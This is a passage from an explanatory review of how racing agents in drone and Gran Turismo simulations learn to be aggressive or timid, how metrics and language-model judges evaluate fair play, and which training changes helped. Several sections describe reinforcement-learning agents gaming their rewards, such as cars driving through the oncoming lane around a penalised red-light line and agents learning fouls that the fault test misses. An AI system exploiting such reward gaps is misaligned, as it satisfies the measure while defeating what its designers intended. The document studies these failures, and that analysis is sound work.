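Geles and colleagues compared training methods on a larger scale. They trained drones in five ways and raced them against each other in simulation:

| Training method | Opponents in training | Average lap | Result in mixed races |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| Independent | Three others learning at the same time | 5.02 s | Safer than single-agent, but unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
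| Self-play with past versions | Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | About 80% race completion |
| League | Earlier versions and a fixed set of other agents | 4.96 s | Highest race completion |
| League, simpler network | Same as league | Not stated | Hit gates more often than opponents |

In league training, an agent trains against past versions of itself and a fixed set of differently trained opponents. In this study, each opponent had a 75 per cent chance of being a past version of the agent. The training program saved a version every 100 iterations and chose newer versions more often, but it kept using the old ones so that the agent would not forget how to deal with them.

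The rest of the time, the opponents came from a set of 20 fixed policies. Four were single-agent policies that flew as fast as possible without observing anyone else. The other 16 were versions of four independently trained agents, saved at different stages of training.

The simpler network received the opponents' positions and velocities as one long list, with zeros for missing opponents. The other methods that used opponent information had an attention network, which could process any number of opponents in any order. The simpler network's poor result shows that training against varied opponents is not enough if an agent cannot make good use of what it observes about them.

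For the main test, the researchers took four saved policies from each method and drew 1,000 combinations of four drones from this pool of 20. Each combination flew 64 races from different starting positions, making 64,000 races in total. Collisions with opponents caused most crashes for every method except league training with the simpler network. Single-agent drones won the most races because they were very fast when they survived.

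The pool in this test contained single-agent and independently trained drones. The league-trained drones had faced both kinds in training, but self-play with past versions had not included them. The test therefore shows that training against a kind of opponent helps against that kind, but it gives less information about opponents unlike any in the league.

The independently trained drones provide the clearest evidence of shared habits. Four of them learned together, each with its own policy, and settled on compatible racing lines. They almost never collided when racing their training partners. But when Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, average race completion fell to about 60 per cent.

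An agent's own copies can therefore be unfamiliar opponents. Suppose one drone has learned to take the inside line while its three partners go wide or hold back. It has never met another drone that does this, and if four copies of it race each other, they all head for the same space.

Geles and colleagues also raced copies against each other to test the methods with different numbers of drones. When four single-agent drones raced together, they had an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate. League training and self-play with past versions both gave about 90 per cent race completion with four drones. Completion fell less under league training as more drones joined, although it still dropped to 56 per cent with eight.

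Averaged over all these group sizes, the crash rate was 23.30 per cent for league training and 77.99 per cent for single-agent training. Much of this reduction of about 70 per cent may have occurred because the single-agent drones could not observe their rivals, rather than because league training varied the opponents. The comparison with independent training is more informative, because those drones could see each other and still crashed into copies of themselves.

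Drones trained by self-play with past versions had a completion rate of about 90 per cent when four copies raced each other, but only about 80 per cent in the mixed races. This fits the idea that unfamiliar opponents cause failures, but the mixed races also included single-agent drones that could not avoid other drones. Some of those opponents would have been dangerous even to a drone that had trained with them.

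### Racing against one human pilot

Geles and colleagues then flew league-trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion:

| Race | Number of races | Drones' completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |
| Four drones, no human | 3 | 90.87% | – |

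The drones had never trained with a human, yet they completed about as much of the race against Schaepper as against each other. Across the nine races, one drone touched Schaepper's in mid-air, during a one-against-one race. In one of the races with three drones, two of the drones collided with each other and Schaepper finished second.

Schaepper completed every time trial when flying alone, so the lower figures do not mean he was generally unable to finish the course. He usually fell behind the drones and took more risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind early often forces human pilots into riskier lines.

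The drones would have had few close encounters with him once they were ahead, so this is also a limited test of how they deal with people. The trials included only one human, and the researchers flew no drones trained with the other methods against him. The results show that league-trained drones can race safely with an unfamiliar human, but not how much of that safety came from the league.

### Self-play drivers that coped with unfamiliar traffic

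The strongest evidence that self-play can prepare agents to deal with unfamiliar ones comes from simulated road traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human data. They then tested it in three simulators with traffic it had not encountered before. It outperformed the best earlier systems in all three, including systems specialised for one of them.

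In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and found that 55.6 per cent were unavoidable because of how other cars behaved, such as swerving into the policy's car. They attributed another 41.7 per cent to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They considered only five avoidable and the policy's fault.

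In nuPlan, another simulator based on recorded traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine resulted from faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four from pedestrians who did not react to the car, and two from other drivers running red lights. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the incidents.

These results are evidence against the general claim that self-play agents fail against unfamiliar opponents. They are weaker evidence against the explanations above, because the training deliberately included difficult drivers. All the road users shared one neural network, but each had different reward weights. Some were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Drivers could not see each other's weights, so they had to cope with whatever the others did.

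Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a policy that could stay safe without cooperation from others, so they added erratic drivers to the training. Up to 5 per cent of the agents sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at random moments. The training therefore included the early braking that GT Sophy's copies did not provide. *TerraZero* (2026), a later paper on simulated driving, describes the method as self-play with random variation of the simulated world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report a version without the erratic drivers, so the contribution of these drivers is unknown.

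The unfamiliar traffic in nuPlan and Waymax was also only partly based on human driving. The scenes began with positions recorded from real traffic, but a program then controlled the other cars, adjusting each car's speed according to its desired speed and the distance to the car ahead. None of these cars tried to overtake the policy's car or keep it behind, as a racing opponent would.

The policy still appears to have been safer among copies of itself. With settings that put safety first, copies drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is a rate of at least one per 900 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the recorded scenes contain sensor errors and may include more difficult encounters per kilometre.

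The cars trained for Tartu used the same broad approach but did worse in unfamiliar traffic. The better of the two policies collided in 2.20 per cent of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for the policy by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. In 14 per cent of the 56 failures the researchers inspected, the car hit a vehicle that had braked, either in front of it or while approaching from the side. In a further 11 per cent, it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it.

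Some encounters in the CARLA simulator ended in a stand-off. When the policy's car pulled out to pass and met an oncoming vehicle, both braked in time but neither made room for the other. The researchers concluded that their policies were "relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles".

The Tartu training varied the reward weights too, but its published description includes no drivers that went blind or braked at random. This may explain some of the difference. The Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size, were trained on far less driving and used a different map, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the erratic drivers.

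Unfamiliar roads can contribute to collisions as much as unfamiliar drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play cars trained on 10 maps collided in 46.6 per cent of tests among rule-based traffic, compared with 10.1 per cent for cars trained on 1,000 maps and 7.6 per cent for cars trained on 50,000. An agent may therefore collide with an unfamiliar driver because it has not learned to handle the road.

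Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving also lowered the collision rate for cars trained on 100 maps, from 34.6 to 22.4 per cent. With three hours of recordings, the rate was slightly higher, at 25.5 per cent. The improvement is consistent with cars learning habits that other traffic shares, but the recordings may also have improved their driving in general.

### Failures that do not need a stranger

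Passivity can appear against any opponent if the penalty for contact is large enough. Sony AI's agent with very large collision penalties pulled over for the game's built-in drivers as well as for people. GT Sophy regularly trained against the built-in drivers, although Sony AI does not specify which opponents this agent trained with. Fanti's "pacifist" agents stopped attacking the opponents they had trained with, so unfamiliarity did not cause their passivity.

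Loopholes can also appear in familiar conditions, because agents find them while learning to collect reward in training. The cars trained for Tartu received a penalty for crossing a coloured line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. The researchers saw this in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. The behaviour depended on a gap in the penalty and did not require another driver to be present.

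Removing GT Sophy's any-collision penalty made it more aggressive in the same test that Sony AI used to compare training opponents. Changing either the penalties or the opponents was therefore enough to cause failures.

Rivals that always move over keep the collision count at zero, so an agent's habit of pushing becomes obvious only when it meets a driver who stays put. It is fair to say that this failure, and habits such as the independently trained drones' racing lines, appear mainly against unfamiliar opponents. That is not true of passivity under a dominant penalty, or of loopholes that an agent can use against anyone.

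The pattern may also partly reflect which opponents could report fouls. The test drivers who raced GT Sophy were unfamiliar opponents, but they were also experts who could recognise a shove or an unfair block. Copies of the agent do not report being shoved off the track. If stewards reviewed races between copies as closely as races against humans, they might find some of the same fouls.

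## How can fair, aggressive and timid agents be told apart?

Training produces far more races than stewards could review, so developers rely mostly on metrics that a program can compute. They need more than one metric, because an agent can avoid collisions by parking beside the track, or finish first by ramming other cars.

A single score that combines finishing position and collisions does not reliably distinguish aggressive agents from timid ones. Suppose first place earns 10 points, fifth place earns 4, and each collision deducts 2. An agent that wins with three collisions and an agent that finishes fifth with none both score 4, although the first may be too aggressive and the second too timid.

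In *CounterPlay* (2026), a study of simulated traffic, a more aggressive setting gave one driving policy a better overall score but also more at-fault collisions. The increase was visible only because the study reported those collisions separately. The choice of opponents also matters, and *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, warns that a policy can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style of play.

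Developers can also compare agents on several measures without adding the scores together. They discard an agent if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The agents that remain form the Pareto frontier. Wurman and colleagues used a Pareto frontier as a first filter for thousands of saved policies, weighing lap time against collisions and time off course. But a frontier includes extremes. A slow car that never goes near other cars stays on it unless a faster car also has no collisions and no time off course, so someone still has to decide which balance of speed and safety is acceptable.

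### Questionable collisions and team score

Wurman and colleagues compared versions of GT Sophy by plotting "questionable collisions" against team score in four-against-four races. The eight finishing places are worth 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, or 39 in total, so tied teams score 19.5 each. If every car finishes, a team scores between 10 and 29.

Using both measures separated the agents that collided too often from those that avoided other cars and scored poorly.

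Wurman and colleagues do not define "questionable" exactly. If the count uses a test of blame similar to the one in the agent's reward, it will share that test's loopholes. An agent that has learned to foul without being penalised would then also look clean in the evaluation.

A low team score can mean that a team is timid or that it is slow. Comparing an agent's pace in traffic with its pace when alone would help tell the two apart. For the July 2021 agents, this comparison would have pointed to hesitation rather than a lack of speed. Developers could also measure how often an agent takes a chance to pass.

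Detecting rare fouls takes many races. Each point on the chart averages ten races. If an agent commits a serious foul in 5 per cent of its races, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten races without one. Developers would need 59 races for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one serious foul.

### Time spent in contact

Another common measure is car collision time, the total time an agent's car spends touching other cars. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it alongside travel time, distance travelled and time spent touching walls.

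Contact time is easy to compute, but it ignores blame, force and consequences. Two seconds of light, harmless rubbing can count twenty times as much as a tenth-of-a-second tap that spins a rival.

Lee and colleagues plotted contact time against winning margin, the distance between their camera-based agent and its best-placed opponent at the finish. From each training run, they took the saved versions with less contact time than a human champion's worst race and chose the one with the largest winning margin. They then tested each chosen version in 500 races.

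This limit is fairly lenient, because an agent can stay below a champion's worst result while touching other cars more than the champion usually does. At Sarthe, the agent had more contact overall than the champion. Lee and colleagues think randomness in the game likely caused this, since small differences early in a race change where the cars are after the first corner, where most collisions happen.

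The human benchmark was also small, since the champion drove three races on each track. The researchers restarted a race if the champion lost control and spun, so any contact that led to such a spin would be missing from the champion's record.

### Race completion

Drones often cannot continue after a crash, so Geles and colleagues measured race completion, the share of a race that a drone flies before a collision ends its run. A drone that hovers at the start scores zero, so this measure detects the most extreme passivity. But a drone that lets every rival past and finishes last can still score 100 per cent.

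Race completion can also count against the victim of a foul. When the drone that Pasumarti and colleagues trained forced its rival into a gate, it put the rival's race at risk rather than its own. An aggressive drone can therefore keep a perfect completion record as long as it doesn't crash.

Ranking agents by wins can give a different result from ranking them by completed races. In the mixed races that Geles and colleagues ran, the single-agent drones had the most wins but failed to finish most of their races.

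### Fouls that leave no collision

The table shows what the measures would record for six invented car-racing agents, assuming that no crash ends their races.

| What the agent does | Finishing place | Contact time | Race completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks beside the track | Last | None | Close to 0% |
| Lets everyone past, then drives alone | Last | None | 100% |
| Rams its way to the front | First | High | 100% |
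| Pushes aside rivals that yield | First | None | 100% |
| Swerves to block, and rivals brake in time | First | None | 100% |
| Races closely and fairly | First | Low | 100% |

The agent that pushes and the agent that blocks have no collisions, so their records are better than that of the fair agent, which occasionally touches a rival because it races closely. Counting questionable collisions would therefore not identify either of them.

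A program can look for blocking in a recording of the cars' positions and speeds. The one-motion and enough-space rules that Huang and colleagues wrote need only that recording, and the automatic referee built by Papuc and colleagues also works without access to the drones' plans. A test should record how often attackers succeed as well as count violations, because in one of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the defender broke no rule but the attacker never got past.

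Pushing is harder to detect because the evidence is in the rival's behaviour. Evaluators could count how often a rival brakes hard or leaves its usual line when the agent approaches, and compare that with how often it does so at the same place when driving alone. Fair pressure can also cause these reactions, so a high count would be a reason to review the recordings rather than proof of a foul.

### Can language models design and judge fair agents?

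The November 2025 study by Ma and colleagues shows how much can depend on these measures. They asked whether language models could take over most of the work of designing a reward for Gran Turismo 7 from the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

Each run of the system had four rounds, which worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
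2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of which agents drove better.
3. The researchers trained an agent with each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can also interpret images, compared every pair of agents using video and data from the game. The system ranked the agents from these comparisons.
5. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote feedback, which GPT-4o used to improve the reward in the next round.

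After the last round, the researchers trained a new agent for five times as long with the selected reward. They repeated the whole process ten times. They also tried a version that generated only one reward function per round, and another in which a language model wrote the feedback instead of a person.

Ma and colleagues evaluated each agent in four-lap races that it started last, against 19 built-in drivers. They used contact time and off-course time as proxies for sportsmanship. To set limits on both, they trained five GT Sophy agents with the reward that Sony's experts had designed, and took the highest contact time and the highest off-course time among them. An agent that exceeded either limit was counted as finishing last. Agents within both limits were called "valid".

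| | Ten rewards per round, human feedback | One reward per round, human feedback | Ten rewards per round, no human feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finishing place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the first car was 318 metres, and a human expert's was 549 metres. The system produced an agent that beat GT Sophy on these measures in only three runs out of ten.

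Human feedback clearly affected how many agents were valid. If it had no effect, a split as uneven as 10 valid agents against 3 would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. The difference in how many agents beat GT Sophy, three against one, is small enough to be chance.

The filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that it predicted which agents would do better only after learning from about 100 comparisons, and each run collected at most 40.

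### How well the model's judgements matched those of experts

Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents without knowing which was which. GPT-4.1 agreed with these experts 74.14 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 78.54 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, because every comparison had to have a winner.

GPT-4.1 depended heavily on data from the game. It agreed with the experts 71.48 per cent of the time when given only the data, but only 62.96 per cent when given only video, which was all the experts used. Newer models may be better at judging video.

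The agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the model can recognise a foul. The judges compared how well the agents achieved the whole goal, including winning, so they could agree because one agent was obviously faster, even if they would disagree about a collision. The agents were also only partly trained, so some of the differences may have been easy to see.

The model received only the first lap or the first three minutes of each recording, whichever was shorter. It compared the agents in 15-second clips, and a language model then used the written descriptions to choose the better agent. Fouls that happened later in the race or were left out of the descriptions could not affect the decision.

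### Why "valid" does not mean fair

The study's most serious limitation is that all its evaluation races were against built-in drivers, which *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) describes as "highly collision averse". When Morrill and colleagues added a collision penalty to their own Gran Turismo 7 test, they left these drivers out because the penalty would not have changed their results.

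If such opponents move out of the way, an agent that pushes can gain places with little contact and still count as valid. But the agent that Lee and colleagues trained did have collisions with built-in drivers at the first corner, so the limits can catch some rough driving.

Contact time is also a poor measure of sportsmanship when the main offence is blocking. An agent that started last and passed most of the field would spend much of the race attacking, so it would have fewer chances to block unfairly than if it had started at the front.

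Ma and colleagues ranked each agent's 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, to reduce the effect of variation among the built-in drivers. This makes typical results easier to compare, but it can remove the races in which an agent caused or suffered its worst crash, which may matter most for a test of fairness.

The limits favoured GT Sophy because all five of its agents passed by definition, which makes it more impressive that some of the new agents finished higher. But to pass, an agent only had to be no worse than the worst GT Sophy agent on each measure, and no steward judged whether that standard was fair. The study also covered just one car on one track.

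Another of its experiments shows why finishing position needs a separate check. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two less successful reward functions until each correlated almost perfectly with the best one. In one case, the retrained agent finished higher but had more collisions. Two rewards can therefore correlate almost perfectly on recorded driving and still produce agents that differ in how often they collide.

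### What a fuller test would contain

A better test would put each agent in the same situations with several kinds of opponent. No one kind would expose every failure.

| Test opponent | Sign of an aggressive agent | Sign of a timid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yields when a car approaches | Drives at it to make it move | Leaves a large gap and does not try to pass |
| Holds its line | Hits it or forces it off the track | Abandons passes that a good driver would complete |
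| Provokes contact by braking early or turning in | Crashes when it had time to avoid it | Gives way every time |

Comparing how an agent behaves against the first two opponents would be particularly useful. If it makes the same move against both and crashes only into the one that doesn't yield, it is relying on its opponent to get out of the way. A fair agent should pass either opponent when there is room and wait when there is not.

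Some collisions may be unavoidable when an opponent provokes contact. Testing skilled human drivers in the same situations could show how many collisions a good driver can prevent. An agent with fewer collisions than the humans is not necessarily better, since it may be giving up positions it had a right to defend.

Morrill and colleagues offer a way to choose a small set of test opponents. They raced 43 saved versions of a learning agent and three built-in drivers against each other, one on one, with 20 races for each pairing. When they limited the test to two opponents and scored only wins, their method chose the same pair in 90 per cent of its runs. One was weak enough to expose the worst agents, and the other won about half its races. The agents that did best against this pair also did best against all 46 opponents.

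These small tests were less accurate when both drivers lost a point for a collision, whoever caused it. A test of fair play may therefore need more opponents than a test of winning. It should also give separate results for each kind of opponent, because an agent that bullies every opponent could still have a good average if only a quarter of them yield.

Human judges would then review recordings without knowing which cars the agents were driving. They should rate aggression and timidity separately and consider blocking as well as contact. At least two people should judge each incident, because the experts in the study by Ma and colleagues often disagreed. Sony AI used human test drivers when it chose its October 2021 agent, but their opinions are harder to compare across studies than ratings of the same recorded situations.

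The judges could not watch every race, so a program would have to select most of the incidents they watch, such as collisions, sudden braking and cars leaving the track. They should also watch some stretches of racing chosen at random, because the program can miss the same fouls that a penalty misses.

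## Which changes reduced aggression without causing timidity?

Sony AI attributes GT Sophy's balance of fair play and competitiveness to its reward function, its ability to anticipate other cars and its training opponents. The experiment with three sets of training opponents is good evidence that the choice of opponents mattered. The evidence for the other two factors is uneven because the team often changed several things at once.

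### A small penalty and a large one

A penalty for contact should remove the advantage of reckless driving but leave fair racing more rewarding than hanging back. A single penalty for any collision may not be able to do both. The invented example below compares four ways of driving near a rival.

| Driving style | Other rewards | Chance of any contact | Chance of a foul that the fault test detects |
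|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hangs back | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Races fairly | 0.30 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Uses a loophole | 0.35 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Drives recklessly | 0.60 | 10% | 8% |

The average net reward for each style is:

net reward = other rewards − (chance of contact × any-collision penalty) − (chance of a detected foul × fault-based penalty)

| Driving style | Any-collision penalty of 4 | Any-collision penalty of 10 | Fault-based penalty of 8 | Any-collision penalty of 2 and fault-based penalty of 8 |
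|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hangs back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races fairly | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.26 | **0.16** |
| Uses a loophole | −0.05 | −0.65 | **0.31** | 0.11 |
| Drives recklessly | **0.20** | −0.40 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

With only an any-collision penalty, the behaviour that earns the most reward is reckless driving if the penalty is below 6 and hanging back if it is above 6. With only a fault-based penalty, exploiting the loophole earns the most. Fair racing earns the most only when the two penalties are combined.

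The small penalty closes this loophole because exploiting it gains only 0.35. If the gain were 0.45, the any-collision penalty would have to rise above 3 to make fair racing the better choice. With a penalty above 5.2, the fair driver would do better to hang back.

In four-against-four races at Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues compared the standard agent with one trained without the any-collision penalty and another trained without any car-collision penalties. Removing more penalties made the agent more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards found both modified agents much too unsportsmanlike.

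The researchers plotted questionable collisions against team score to show the effect of removing penalties, as they did for the choice of training opponents. The collision scale runs to 120 on the penalties chart and only 50 on the opponents chart, which suggests that removing penalties did more harm than choosing poor opponents. They discuss the increase in aggression but not whether it won the agents more points. Extra points would have been of little use in a real match if stewards had disqualified the agents.

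The test is good evidence that GT Sophy needed the any-collision penalty. It is weaker evidence for the heavier penalties, because no version dropped them while keeping the any-collision penalty. The main reason to think the heavier penalties helped is the team's experience at Sarthe, where relying on a larger any-collision penalty made the agents timid.

### Practice and skill

A skilful agent can race close to other cars under a penalty that would make a less skilful one hang back. Sony AI attributes GT Sophy's improvement mainly to larger neural networks, better learning algorithms, practice in set situations and better descriptions of nearby cars.

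The network used in the July time trials had two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and the one used in the October races had four. The learning algorithm estimated a range of possible future rewards for each action, whereas a standard version estimates only the average. Wurman and colleagues found that without this feature, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap when driving alone at Lago Maggiore. They did not test the feature's effect on collisions.

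A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver helped the team identify traffic situations to practise that were likely to decide a race. At Sarthe, GT Sophy practised eight-car starts, slipstream passes and the final chicane in light traffic. It also practised on the full track with up to seven opponents nearby. In the slipstream exercises, simple controllers kept some opponents on a chosen line, such as the left side of the track, so that GT Sophy could not rely on always passing on the same side.

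The team also used GT Sophy's mistakes at Sarthe for training. If the agent lost control during an evaluation, the training program saved the situation from shortly before and started further practice from it.

Agents could still forget a skill when, by chance, several training updates in a row included few examples of it. To prevent this, the team stored the experience from each kind of practice separately and drew a fixed share of the examples in every update from each store.

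Wurman and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in races against a slightly less competitive version of GT Sophy, where 19.5 points was a tie:

| Training | Team score |
|---|---:|
| Standard | 19.73 |
| No controlled opponents | 19.41 |
| No slipstream practice | 18.57 |
| No slipstream practice, all experience in one store | 16.73 |
| No passing reward | 14.88 |

Storing experience separately seems to have mattered more than the slipstream exercises. The small difference for controlled opponents could be due to chance. These scores show that the training made GT Sophy more competitive, but not whether it made the agent fairer.

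### Three descriptions of nearby cars

An agent cannot leave room for a car it does not detect. Sony AI tried three ways of representing opponents in the neural network's input.

The first used virtual rays that spread out from the agent's car. Each ray gave the distance to the first opponent it hit, or a maximum value if it hit nothing. Sony AI used up to 24 rays. If all 24 were evenly spaced, neighbouring rays would be about 5 metres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so a car could fit between them undetected. An opponent could also be hidden behind another car.

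The distances measured by the rays did not directly indicate speed, so the agent could not easily tell that a car ahead was braking. It also could not tell whether two rays had hit the same car or different ones. Most rays hit nothing and provided little information.

The second description divided the area around the agent into a grid. If the centre of an opponent's car was in a cell, the inputs for that cell gave the network details such as the car's velocity, steering angle and relative position. This solved the problem of missing speeds, but if two cars were in the same cell, the agent received information only about the nearer one.

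The grid could also make the network's output change sharply when an opponent had barely moved, because crossing the edge of a cell shifted the opponent's details to a different set of inputs. More training could have smoothed out these changes, but only for situations that came up in training, so they might have reappeared against human drivers who positioned their cars differently.

Sony AI eventually settled on two sorted lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each starting with the closest in race order. The lists covered cars up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind. Each had room for seven cars, enough for every opponent in an eight-car race. An opponent's details moved to different inputs only when the order of the cars changed, which happened much less often than a car crossing the edge of a cell.

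Sony AI explains why it rejected the rays and the grid but gives no collision counts for the three descriptions of opponents. Geles and colleagues tested the description separately with their racing drones. The league-trained drones whose simpler network received opponents as a plain list performed worse than drones that could not observe opponents.

Geles and colleagues attribute this to missing entries and the arbitrary order of the opponents. GT Sophy's lists also had empty places, but they were sorted so that the closest car ahead always came first. The drone result therefore supports the view that the description of opponents matters, but it does not show that a sorted list is a poor choice.

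### Seeing which way a rival is pointing

GT Sophy's lists treated each opponent as a single point with a position, velocity and acceleration, and did not include which way the car was pointing. Orientation matters because a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 3.2 metres of the track's width when it is turned 20 degrees to the side. Orientation cannot be reliably inferred from velocity, since a sliding car can travel in one direction while pointing in another.

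Lee and colleagues' camera-based agent could perceive orientation. It drove using small images from a forward-facing camera and information about its own car's motion and controls. A memory network helped it keep track of cars that had left the camera's view. Without this memory, the agent could not overtake any opponents.

On the narrow Tokyo Expressway track, the agent won by larger margins than GT Sophy and two expert human players. Lee and colleagues think the agent probably judged gaps better because it could tell which way other cars were pointing. Sony AI's 2026 retrospective presents this explanation as established, but no experiment tested it by removing the orientation information.

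The comparison also used a newly trained version of GT Sophy that had practised only against built-in drivers. The camera-based agent had practised against the same kind of opponent, so comparing the two designs was reasonable. The result does not show that the camera-based agent would have beaten the GT Sophy that won in October 2021.

At Sarthe, however, the camera-based agent spent more time in contact with other cars than GT Sophy did. Lee and colleagues suggest that GT Sophy's precise information about other cars' positions helped it avoid collisions at the first corner. The camera's limited view may have contributed to the extra contact, since a driver in a crowded corner also needs to know about cars alongside and behind. Seeing a rival's orientation may have helped the agent overtake, but there is no evidence that it reduced collisions.

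### Choosing which agents would race

Training did not produce one finished agent. Even after GT Sophy stopped improving overall, one saved policy might be slightly better at slipstream passes and the next slightly better in the chicane. Wurman and colleagues chose among thousands of policies in five stages:

1. Each policy drove one race against other agents, and a program kept those with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and time off course.
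2. The remaining policies completed a fixed set of tests of speed and skills, such as starting and using the slipstream.
3. A human committee studied the rankings, plots and videos and chose a few policies that seemed competitive and well behaved.
4. These policies raced each other in a tournament, and the committee compared their team scores and collisions.
5. The finalists raced test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

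Human reviewers can catch an agent that exploits a loophole, because they judge its driving rather than the reward it earned. But choosing among agents cannot help if they all drive badly. When the test drivers rejected the agents just before the July match, Sony AI had to train new ones.

In the October race at Sarthe, GT Sophy switched from its starter policy to a more competitive one at a set distance of 2,100 metres. In July, one of the agents had spun after switching policies mid-turn.

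The starter policy did not prevent the October collision in the first chicane that sent the leading GT Sophy to last place. Wurman and colleagues do not say who was at fault, and one race start is not enough to tell whether the policy reduced the risk of collisions.

Immediately after the official race, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy used the starter policy throughout. The results were similar, so the second policy may have added little. But one race is weak evidence, and Wurman and colleagues do not report the collisions in the rematch.

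### Which effects can be told apart

The team made too many changes between July and October to tell from the 104–52 victory which mattered most. It used a larger network, introduced new practice and opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. The improvement just before the July match is also hard to interpret, because Sony AI adjusted other training settings along with the penalties and then picked the best of the new agents.

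The separate experiments are more informative. The table lists those that Sony AI and Wurman and colleagues report for GT Sophy:

| Change | Tested separately? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Any-collision penalty | Yes | Questionable collisions and team score |
| Heavier penalties for clear fouls | No, removed only together with the any-collision penalty | Questionable collisions and team score |
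| Training opponents | Yes | Questionable collisions and team score |
| Slipstream practice | Yes | Team score and success at passing |
| Learning algorithm | Yes, in solo driving | Lap time |
| Larger network | No | – |
| Description of nearby cars | No | – |
| Policy selection | No | – |

Only the experiments on penalties and training opponents measured collisions. Sony AI claims that greater skill let GT Sophy race closely without becoming timid. This is plausible, but the claim rests mainly on the team's experience of developing the agent.

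Developers can also look inside an agent to see which part of the reward is influencing it. MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a method for doing this. Two of them, MacGlashan and Devlic, also worked on GT Sophy. A standard agent learns one estimate of its future reward, while their method learns an estimate for each component:

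Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

Here Q is the total future reward the agent predicts for an action, Qᵢ is its prediction for one component, such as passing or contact, and wᵢ is that component's weight. The researchers also define a measure of how much each component influences the agent's decisions. Their agent performed about as well as one trained with a single estimate.

This method could help show whether the any-collision penalty causes an agent to brake whenever a rival comes alongside. It would not show whether the agent was right to brake, because that depends on what the rival would have done.

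### Adjusting a trained agent

Retraining an agent to make it gentler is slow and may spoil its other skills. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusted GT Sophy while it drove, without changing its policy or knowing its original reward.

Their program starts with the actions that GT Sophy would take and generates many random variations. A learned model of the car predicts where each sequence of actions would lead. The program scores the sequences and combines them, giving the best ones the most weight. The score is:

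S = Σₜ γᵗ [r(xₜ, uₜ) + ω log π(uₜ | xₜ)]

The new reward r expresses the desired change, such as a penalty for leaving the course. The state and action at step t are xₜ and uₜ, and γ discounts later steps. The term log π(uₜ | xₜ) is higher for actions that GT Sophy is likely to choose, and ω sets how strongly the program favours them. This term preserves much of what GT Sophy learned from its original reward.

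Wang and colleagues used the method to stop GT Sophy from cutting across the grass. They compared it with Residual-SAC, which trains a new policy based on the old one. The results are averages over 30 laps:

| Version | Lap time | Time steps off course | Laps of driving data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original GT Sophy | 117.77 s | 93.13 | – |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.34 s | 9.03 | About 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI, fine-tuned | 122.93 s | 4.43 | About 2,100 |
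| Residual-SAC | 130.00 s | 0.87 | Over 80,000 |

The fine-tuned version spent about 95 per cent less time off course but lost more than five seconds per lap. That is a large loss in top-level racing. In the July 2021 time trial at Lago Maggiore, GT Sophy beat the best human lap by only about 0.2 seconds.

The method needs much less data than Residual-SAC, but Sony AI's retrospective overstates the difference. Its figure of 100 laps covers only the fine-tuning and leaves out the roughly 2,000 laps that Wang and colleagues used to train the model of the car.

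Residual-SAC stayed on course most reliably, but Wang and colleagues considered it too conservative. They also tried a version of their own method that left out the preference for GT Sophy's usual actions and scored only staying on course. That version could not complete a lap, and they point out that a car could satisfy its score by standing still.

The experiment measured lap time and time off course but not contact with rivals. In principle, the new reward could penalise contact or closeness instead, but the program would have to predict what other cars will do. If it always predicted that rivals would move over, it could choose the same pushing manoeuvres that agents learn against yielding opponents.

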